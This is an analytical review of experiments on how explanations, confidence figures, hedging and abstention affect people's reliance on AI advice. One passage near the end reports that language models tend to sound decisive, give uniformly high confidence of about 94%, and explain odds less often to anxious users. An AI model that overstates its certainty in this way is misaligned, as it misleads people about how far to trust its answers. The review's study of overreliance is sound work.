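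The experiment supports this only weakly, because the researchers randomised only the explanations. The rest of the model compares people who gave different ratings. A person who likes AI may rate it as clear, competent and responsible and also follow it more often. Switching answers could also have caused the ratings, since someone who has just replaced several of their own answers with the AI's has good reason to say the AI was responsible for the outcome.

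The direct benefit is fragile too. It barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for trust and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches, which depends only on the random assignment, was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people (p is about 0.14).

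Matschak and colleagues emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. Yet perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on both, at 0.173 for harmful switches and 0.174 for helpful ones. This looks like the familiar pattern of people accepting more advice, both good and bad.

### Following a rule instead of weighing each case

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In the dual-process account of overreliance, a person who faces many similar decisions saves effort by adopting a rule, such as following the AI's advice unless something looks odd. An explanation then reassures them that the rule is safe, and they don't examine what the explanation says. If this account is right, people will put little effort into assessing the AI's reasons and will accept right and wrong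 advice at similar rates.

Matschak and colleagues use this theory to interpret their results, but they did not measure either kind of thinking. They also say that an explanation can have the opposite effect when it conflicts with a person's view and makes them reconsider. Because the theory allows explanations to cause either more or less thinking, it will fit almost any result unless researchers measure the thinking itself, which Matschak and colleagues suggest doing by tracking eye and mouse movements. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge their own knowledge better by making it easy to see where their reasoning differed from the model's.

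Some evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came with an explanation. They may have stopped thinking about the answer, or the explanation may have already answered the question they would have asked.

Following a rule, such as always accepting the AI's answer, can also be sensible. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people answering multiple-choice questions were right 51% of the time with one model and 45% with the other, while the models themselves were right 52% and 47% of the time. Participants would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. On a rival account, people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the likely benefit, in which case they might deliberately ignore the AI's explanation.

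### Wrong reasons for right advice

A false explanation can do harm even when the advice is right, because people may learn from it. False information about an event can distort a person's memory of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein et al., 2025) looked for a similar effect in AI explanations.

Researchers asked 160 people to identify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants practised on six images without AI, then were split into four groups of 40 to judge 12 images. One group had no AI. The other three had an AI that always identified the style correctly, but one group saw no explanation, one saw a correct explanation, and one saw a wrong explanation that described features of another style. Everyone then judged six new images without AI and described each style in writing.

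| Group | Right answers, first 12 images | Right answers afterwards, no AI | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The results do not support the abstract's claim that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task themselves. People who had seen wrong explanations scored about 11 points higher on the final images than on the practice images. They finished with about the same score as people who had seen only advice, and the gap between them and people who had seen correct explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Their score dropped sharply once the AI was gone, but so did the advice-only group's, and both groups had lost advice that was always right.

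The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046), though not significantly less accurately than people who had no AI. The wrong explanations therefore seem to have made some people worse at describing the styles, without measurably affecting how well they recognised them. The recognition test was not very sensitive, however, because it had only six images, each worth 17 points.

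People also rejected correct advice more often when its explanation was wrong than when the explanation was right (p = 0.021), so they cannot all have been treating the explanation only as a sign of competence. They could open a description of each style during the task, and some may have noticed that the reasons did not fit the label.

### Which causes the evidence separates

The presence of reasons can't be the only thing that makes an explanation persuasive. Like the wrong explanations of buildings, the self-contradictory explanations in the chatbot experiment were less persuasive than consistent ones, and Nourani and colleagues found that meaningless explanations made a classifier seem less accurate. Content matters, at least when people can see that something is wrong with it. When they can't, as with some of the wrong diagnoses in the skin study, the presence of reasons could still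 account for much of the persuasion.

Trust is harder to separate from overestimated accuracy. Matschak and colleagues measured trust by asking whether the AI was competent at estimating car prices, which is nearly the same as asking how accurate it was. Trust and responsibility were also correlated in their data (0.645), so the experiment cannot establish that each has its own effect.

It is also hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they overestimate an AI's accuracy or follow its advice as a general rule. Someone who believes the AI is right 85% of the time and cannot judge individual cases does best by always accepting its advice. Researchers could tell all participants the AI's true accuracy and show explanations to only half. If explanations still raised acceptance of wrong advice, overestimated accuracy could not be the main cause. To test the role of responsibility, researchers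 could tell a random half of participants that they will have to justify their decisions, and see whether explanations affect that half less.

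## When an explanation makes an error easier to catch

If people accept advice because checking it seems like too much work, an explanation that makes checking easy should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments. They argue that overreliance is at least partly a choice in which people weigh effort against reward, often without noticing.

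### The effort of solving, checking and accepting

Someone who receives advice can solve the problem alone, use the explanation to check the advice, or simply accept it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this comparison in words, but a little algebra makes it easier to follow. Let V be what a right answer is worth to the person, in the same units as effort:

value of solving alone = s × V − effort of solving

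value of checking = c × V − effort of checking

value of accepting = a × V

Here s, c and a are the person's estimates of the chance of getting the right answer by solving, checking and accepting. Accepting takes almost no effort, so checking is better than accepting when

(c − a) × V > effort of checking

Checking an AI's explanation is better than solving the problem alone if it takes less effort and is about as accurate. Solving alone is better when checking would take as much work and the answer matters enough to justify that work. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is best when neither checking nor solving would improve it enough to be worth the effort.

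Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because they mostly used explanations that were as hard to check as the task itself. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing its estimate for each ingredient. Checking those estimates takes about as much work as estimating the whole meal, so the explanation gives people no new reason to check.

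On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow and a right answer is worth a lot.

### Five experiments with mazes

Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. Some groups also saw the AI's path to that exit drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main set of mazes without it.

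The researchers recruited 731 people online. The second and third experiments reused groups from earlier ones, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 731.

| Experiment | People | What differed | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Small, medium or large maze, with or without a drawn path | Lower with the path on large mazes, no clear difference on the others |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Path drawn on the maze or written out in words | Lower with the drawn path on medium and large mazes |
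| 3 | 286 (31 new) | Five displays, two of which made errors more obvious | Zero with the most obvious display |
| 4 | 114 | One cent or 50 cents for each right answer, with or without a drawn path | Lower with 50 cents, and lower with the path |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | Not measured |

If the paper's model estimates are on a log-odds scale, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on large mazes were about 5.7 times as high for people who didn't see the drawn path as for people who did. The ratio was about 2.5 on medium mazes and 1.2 on small ones.

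These ratios rise with difficulty, as the account predicts, but they are very imprecise. The ratio for small mazes could be anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 9, so the experiment cannot show that explanations make no difference on easy tasks. The range for medium mazes also overlaps the range for large ones.

Experiment 2 replaced the drawn path with a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", which people can follow only by finding each step on the maze. People who got the list had about five times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion as people who saw the drawn path, and about the same odds as people who got no explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation made people trust the AI, the list should have raised overreliance compared with no explanation.

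In Experiment 3, one display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this display accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, and each received about three wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. That seems right, but the display is an odd model for real systems, because software that can detect where the path crosses a wall could reject the answer without involving a person.

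Experiment 4 varied the bonus for a right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always gives the right answer, checking raises the expected bonus per maze by 10 cents when a right answer pays 50 cents, and by a fifth of a cent when it pays one cent. At the experiment's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a participant earns those amounts in 30 seconds and just over half a second. People did accept fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. Drawing the path on the maze had a bigger estimated effect than paying 50 times as much, which is encouraging for designers, who usually cannot change the reward for a right answer.

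Experiment 5 measured how much people valued an explanation. They chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation too, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller offer over five choices to find the amount at which each person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones. They also gave up about 19 more credits, or about two cents, for a drawn path than for a written one.

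The exact amounts may not be reliable. Under the formula printed in the paper, someone who always chose the explanation would end with an offer of about 33 credits, when the method should push the offer close to zero. The formula could be misprinted. Vasconcelos and colleagues take the results as proof that people strategically decide to overrely, but wanting an explanation that saves work is only indirect evidence of that.

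Their appendix reports two earlier experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with an explanation that highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers found no large effect and stopped both experiments early. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, since at least 7 of 17 people in one hard condition and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching.

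This may well be the reason, but it also shows a weakness in the account. Nobody measured effort separately from overreliance, so a researcher can always attribute a failed prediction to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. The account would be easier to disprove if researchers timed people solving problems and checking explanations before looking at whether they overrelied.

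### Having something to check against

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a related condition, verifiability, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the claim that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify that the AI is correct. For an explanation to be worthwhile, it should also make verifying the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. The drawn path meets both conditions, because following one line and looking for walls is easier than trying the many dead ends in a large maze.

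Zhang and colleagues tested a more common kind of explanation, highlighted words. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple classifier's answer appeared above the text, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

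The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the share that each profession would get if everyone guessed. A biography scores 0 if everyone picks the same profession and 1 if people choose at random. The 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong scored from 0.1, where about 92% of people picked the same profession, to 0.66, where about 47% did. Zhang and colleagues chose these biographies because most volunteers in a preliminary study had disagreed with the AI about them, so agreement with the AI in the main experiment was more likely to reflect its influence.

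People accepted wrong answers more often as the biographies became harder. On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have slightly increased overreliance. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118).

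The benefit was also partial, because at every level of difficulty people accepted more wrong answers with the AI than they would have given without it, whether or not they saw highlights. Zhang and colleagues split the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and found no significant difference in this increase between the displays with and without highlights in any group. The study used 14 biographies, many of similar difficulty, so the pattern needs repeating with more material.

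This differs from the maze results, where explanations helped most on the hardest problems, probably because the two experiments made problems hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work, but it has one right answer that any patient person can find. A hard biography is as quick to read as an easy one, but it fits several professions. Knowing which words influenced the AI does not help much if the reader cannot tell whether those words suggest a professor or a physician.

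The easy biographies fit the verifiability account less well. Someone who can name the profession in a few seconds does not need help to check the AI, so highlights should have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues expected this and were surprised when the highlights did matter. Perhaps a highlight on an irrelevant word made the AI's mistake look silly. A weaker version of verifiability fits better, in which people need some independent idea of the right answer before an explanation can help them see an error, even if it doesn't save them any work.

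Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison by Wang and Yin, in which explanations that showed how much each feature contributed improved participants' reliance on the AI in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about.

### Three formats for radiologists

Experts usually have more knowledge to check an explanation against. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, typing each diagnosis rather than choosing it from a list. The cases came from a series of image puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

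One group worked alone. The other three saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought output gave step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis. The researchers kept the model's mistakes in all three formats.

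| Format | Radiologists | Average length (words) | AI right (of 20 cases) | Accuracy compared with no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 63 | 15 | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 209 | 13 (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 | 16 | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

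Spitzer and colleagues report ranges because they counted cases separately according to whether the reasoning accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. It also beat both standard output, by 7.2 points (p = 0.040), and ranked diagnoses, by 9.7 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the AI's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw the standard output.

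The advantage over standard output seems to have come from cases where the AI was correct. The figures imply that radiologists gave the AI's correct diagnosis in about 74% of all their answers with step-by-step reasoning and about 67% with standard output. This gap accounts for nearly all of the 7.2-point advantage. It arose partly because the model was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step, and partly because radiologists followed its correct diagnoses more often.

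Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the model's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still outperformed standard output when they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the reasoning were correct (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the AI's support made the most difference. The model was also more accurate on its own than any group of radiologists, so following it more often would have tended to help.

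The ranked list did badly. In three of the seven cases where the model's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, and radiologists still usually went with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop looking for others. The justification for each condition may also have made the ranking look more careful than it was. With 23 to 30 people in each group, some of the differences could also be because one group happened to include better radiologists.

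The experiment also shows the limits of using step-by-step reasoning to catch errors. When the diagnosis was wrong, the reasoning was always wrong too, because the model had written it to lead to that diagnosis. A radiologist had to know enough medicine, or look closely enough at the scan, to see which step was false, because checking whether the steps led to the conclusion would not reveal the error.

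### Evidence that people can open

Designers can also give people the material they need to judge an answer for themselves. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers even though most people never opened one. Warren and colleagues tested the effect of making evidence easier to reach by putting two documents behind boxes that people could open on the same screen as the AI's prediction.

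Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why it was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim.

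| What came with the verdict | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty figure only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the predictions were not statistically significant. The rates give a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.0 in all three groups, so people told right predictions from wrong ones about equally well with and without explanations.

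Explanations changed how much people read. Many seem to have treated the explanation as a summary of the documents, which saved them some work. This apparently did little harm here, perhaps because each explanation referred to particular passages that people could look up. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could also quote evidence selectively, which would be harder to notice in longer documents.

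Everyone in the experiment could open the documents. Without a group that had no evidence, we can't tell how much the evidence helped, or whether it helped more than explanation. Comparisons with other experiments are also uncertain because doubtful participants could choose to do more research without spending any time on it, whereas a fact-checker who makes the same choice has to do the work.

Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources from the evidence, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Some trusted documents more when they contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from. A document can therefore persuade people for superficial reasons, just as an explanation can.

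Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, applied the same idea to claims that an AI derives from data. In their example, a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.3% of phone users in South Africa add something to the basket but leave before the checkout. Most chatbots offer only the code behind such a figure. The researchers' system lets the user hover over the number to see how the AI calculated it: 67.3% of these visitors added an item to the basket, 36% went on to the checkout, and the difference is 31.3%.

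The hover panel also shows that the 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Among those who had put something in the basket, nearly half left before paying, which would be a more worrying figure for the shop. A manager who cannot read code could see this in the panel in a few seconds.

In two online experiments with 90 people each, Law and colleagues compared these citations with two alternatives, code and no explanation. When all the claims were correct, people rated them as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. When some were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with either alternative. Designers want explanations to have both effects, but the researchers were testing their own technique, and they measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not whether they acted on them.

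### When the answer cannot be checked by eye

A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, but very few explanations provide such proof. For example, every statement in a paragraph about a mole's colour and border could be true of both a harmless mole and a melanoma. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, and that the highlights common in image and text classification show only part of what a model does. They also found in pilot studies that small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results.

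Checking is worthwhile only if it makes the person more likely to be right than accepting the AI's answer would (c > a). In a maze, careful checking almost guarantees the right answer. When judging an ambiguous biography or skin spot, a person may read the whole explanation and still be no more likely to be right than the AI. Checking then isn't worth any effort, however short or clear the explanation is.

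This supports the objection that people most need explanations where they are least able to check them. The objection applies mainly to decisions that are hard because the answer is uncertain. Other decisions are hard because they require a long search, such as for the contract clause that affects a payment or the source of an error in a spreadsheet. An AI that points to the clause or the cell can save a lot of work, and the person can still confirm the result. Many professional tasks are hard in both ways. A radiologist can quickly check whether a scan shows the mass that the AI describes, but may remain unsure what the mass is.

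More accurate AI gives people less reason to check its answers. If checking always gives the right answer, it raises a person's chance of being right by 20 percentage points when the AI is 80% accurate, but by only five when the AI is 95% accurate. Checking takes the same effort in both cases, which may be one reason why people become complacent with reliable systems. The person who saves that effort may also not be the one harmed by the error. A doctor might want to avoid missing a melanoma out of professional pride and fear of a complaint, but the patient has more to lose.

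Expertise can make an explanation easier to check, though how much easier is uncertain. The physicians in the skin study seemed to resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but they had few correct answers that those suggestions could have changed. The radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw standard output or step-by-step reasoning, but fewer than 40% when they saw a ranked list. Their expertise was apparently not enough when the format discouraged them from using it.

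Zhang and colleagues suggest explaining how a model works when decisions are easy and numerous, as in clear-cut content moderation cases, where a supervisor can quickly spot a misclassified post. For harder decisions, they prefer information that experts already know how to judge. They cite researchers who supported AI predictions of heart disease with diagrams of how a murmur's loudness changes, which cardiologists already use. Others attached references to medical literature, because clinicians check colleagues' suggestions in a similar way.

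## Showing how uncertain the system is

To decide whether an answer is worth checking, a person needs some idea of how likely that particular answer is to be right. Designers can show this as a percentage, a range or a hedging word, or they can make the system decline to answer when it is unsure.

### Four ways to show doubt

To use a confidence percentage, a person has to compare it with their own chance of being right, which they may not know. They also have to interpret the figure correctly. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the AI judged the claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty. Someone who read this as a 31% chance that the claim was false would conclude that it was probably true. But the figure was based on how evenly the model's scores were spread between the two answers, and the evidence did contradict the claim.

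When the advice is a number, a range is a suitable way to show uncertainty. Suppose an AI estimates that a car is worth $14,000 to $17,000, and a buyer wants to know whether it is worth more than $15,000. The buyer needs to know whether the true value falls inside such ranges half the time or 95% of the time, and whether values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. A curve of the whole probability distribution would show both, but it takes longer to read. None of the experiments below tested such a range or curve.

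A verbal hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", is quick to read, but the person has to guess how much doubt it expresses. If the system declines to answer, the person can misread only the refusal, but has to do the whole task alone.

### When a confidence figure can help

A confidence figure is well calibrated if answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, and so on for every other value. An AI that is right on 80 of 100 cases and shows 80% on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help users tell which 20 answers are wrong. To help with that, the figure has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

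In an invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. It is confident on 60 of the 100 and unsure on the other 40. A person accepts its answer when it is confident and decides alone when it is unsure.

| What the figure does | AI right on the 60 confident cases | AI right on the 40 unsure cases | Person right alone on the 40 unsure cases | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
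| Higher on right answers | 56 | 24 | 28 | 84 |
| Unrelated to being right | 48 | 32 | 28 | 76 |
| Higher on right answers, but the person finds the same cases hard | 56 | 24 | 22 | 78 |

Someone who ignored the figure and accepted every answer would get 80 right, so the figure helps only in the top row. In the middle row, it leads the person to decide cases that the AI would have got right just as often as the others. In the bottom row, the figure is as good as in the top row, but the person does worse than the AI on the cases the AI is unsure about.

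People follow a certainty figure even when it is uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose their eight claims so that the AI was as likely to be right at low certainty as at high certainty. Participants still used its prediction 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. They could not have known this, and in real systems the figure is usually somewhat informative, as the models' internal probabilities were in the quiz experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

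The written explanations of the AI's certainty made no clear difference to reliance, and they may have been hard to use. The one for the windmill claim listed one passage that raised the AI's certainty and two that lowered it. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

### Following the figure without doing better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a confidence figure that matched the AI's accuracy. They asked 72 people to guess whether a person in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants gave their own answer and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw a message saying how often the model was correct for similar people, such as eight times out of ten. The message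 gave a frequency because earlier work had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who were shown it switched more often than the first group when the AI's confidence was above 80%, but the two groups differed little below that. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer. By this test, showing the AI's confidence calibrated people's reliance as intended.

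Final accuracy did not improve, however. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, even when it was unsure (bottom row of the table). When it was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had tried to give some participants an advantage. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and told these participants that they knew something the model did not. This made no significant difference to final accuracy either, perhaps because the second model was almost as accurate as the first. The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed modest effects.

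### Confidence labels against a fuller display

Confidence information takes up space that explanations could use. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested the two together. In the study, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and allowing for conditions such as rain on the route. An aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

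For 100 missions, the display showed only how much importance the Recommender gave each factor. For the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar charts of the sums behind the scores. If the calculation left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

Just over half of the students (67) also saw whether the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, and each appeared on half of the missions.

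| Average | Less detail, no label | More detail, no label | Less detail, label | More detail, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

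More detail helped students tell right advice from wrong, sped up their correct decisions by about a second and slightly lowered their workload ratings. All of the gain came when the advice was right. With every display, students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, although the charts contained everything they needed to catch it. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that more transparency may also make people rely too much on wrong advice.

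The confidence label had no significant effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability, but it changed how readily students agreed with the advice. On missions marked "highly confident", they accepted 91% of the right advice and 36% of the wrong advice, compared with 87% and 26% on missions marked "somewhat confident". They were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong under both labels.

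Correct decisions took an average of 10.3 seconds under the higher label and 12.0 under the lower one, and workload ratings were 4.2 and 4.5. Students saved time and effort on one half of the missions but spent that time and effort on the other half.

Students would have gained little from the label even if they had used it perfectly. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they were right about 83% of the time. If they had accepted every "highly confident" suggestion and solved the rest at their practice level, they would have been right on about 86.5% of missions. The average rates imply that they were actually right on about 85% with the label and 84% without it. The comparison is rough because students probably improved after practice, but it suggests that a label helps little when people can already work out the answer in the time they have.

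The researchers had also hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to check the charts when the charts mattered most. If so, extra detail should have helped more when students also had labels, but it did not.

Other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review have mixed results. In two by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. Seeing a decision aid's certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1 did not help them use it better. But McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots deciding how to respond to ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they saw the system's changing confidence.

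The advice the pilots received was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% at low confidence, so rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good rule. Many pilots reported doing so, which meant rejecting some advice that was right. A difference between 90% and 60% accuracy doesn't support such a simple rule. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that labels may be more useful to people who have a second task and less time to check, but their experiment did not test this.

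### An uncertainty display that drivers had to watch

A person reads the uncertainty label on a piece of advice once, but has to keep checking the display of a continuously running system to notice when its uncertainty changes.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested a display of the system's uncertainty with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while the driver searched for targets on a tablet. Fog, which makes a car's sensors less reliable, came and went. Half of the drivers had an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before it would hit a stopped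 vehicle.

Drivers with the display took over more safely. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other drivers, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from having watched the road beforehand. They also answered more questions correctly about the traffic around them. Their trust in the car rose and fell with the visibility, while the other drivers' trust stayed level, even though everyone could see the fog through the windscreen.

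Drivers with the uncertainty display reported significantly more effort, and in interviews they particularly disliked having to watch it for changes. Before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They completed fewer searches on the tablet even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty, so it took up attention when nothing was wrong. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up this effort for long with a car that drives safely.

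An earlier experiment by Helldin and others found less conflict between the two tasks. Drivers who saw the system's uncertainty as a row of seven bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without the bars, but still took control faster.

The only failure in Kunze's experiment came when the display showed the most uncertainty, and every driver met the fog in the same order. This matches the top row of the invented example, where the signal is high when the system is about to fail. Drivers who had learned to relax at 50 beats a minute might do worse than the others if the car failed in clear weather, but the experiment didn't test that.

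A signal that people can notice without looking is one way to avoid constant checking. Kunze and colleagues (2018), in *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties*, tested vibrations in the car seat. Stronger vibrations, and long pulses with short breaks, worked well to tell people that uncertainty had passed a threshold, but they advise against using vibration to signal a fall in uncertainty. A seat that vibrates too often would have the same problems as any other warning that interrupts people.

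### Hedging words from language models

Chatbots could express doubt in the same sentence as the answer, so people would have no separate signal to monitor. Warren and colleagues and Wolczynski and colleagues both cite 2024 work by Kim and others in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced overreliance when people were looking up information.

Language models rarely hedge this way unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. In one study it covers (Harsha and others, 2023), models that had to state their confidence in their explanations gave an average of 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. This figure has the same flaw as the one in the middle row of the example. In another (Jackson and others, 2025), models were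 less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a person may most need to know the odds. People are likely to rely too much on such models as a result, a problem described in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

Even if a model hedged at the right moments, readers could interpret its words differently. One may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accounts for this by giving each expression a spread of confidence values instead of a single number. It fits a curve to up to 180 ratings of each expression in different sentences. Language models supply these ratings, guided by examples of how people rated similar phrases. The method may help a model pick a better word, but readers will still interpret it differently.

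The "highly" and "somewhat confident" labels in the vehicle experiment avoided this difficulty because the students had learned what percentage each one meant, but chatbot users get no such training.

### Declining to answer

A system that abstains gives no answer where it would otherwise show a low confidence figure. In the invented example, an AI that abstained on its 40 unsure cases would force everyone to decide those cases alone. This would give 84 right answers if the person were good at those cases, but only 78 if the person found them hard too, compared with 80 from accepting every AI answer.

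Withholding advice may also save effort. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the four middle decisions. The researchers compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

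The results depended on how highly participants rated their own financial skills. The 30% who rated themselves highest were labelled experts.

| | Always advised | Sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Advice accepted, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden of using the advice (1 to 5), self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden of using the advice (1 to 5), others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

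When the system abstained, the burden fell by about a fifth for self-rated experts but not for the others, who still had to make the decision, now without help. People's responses to abstention depended on how expert they believed they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict those responses.

Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment in the group that always got it, but rose from 61% to 67% in the group with abstentions.

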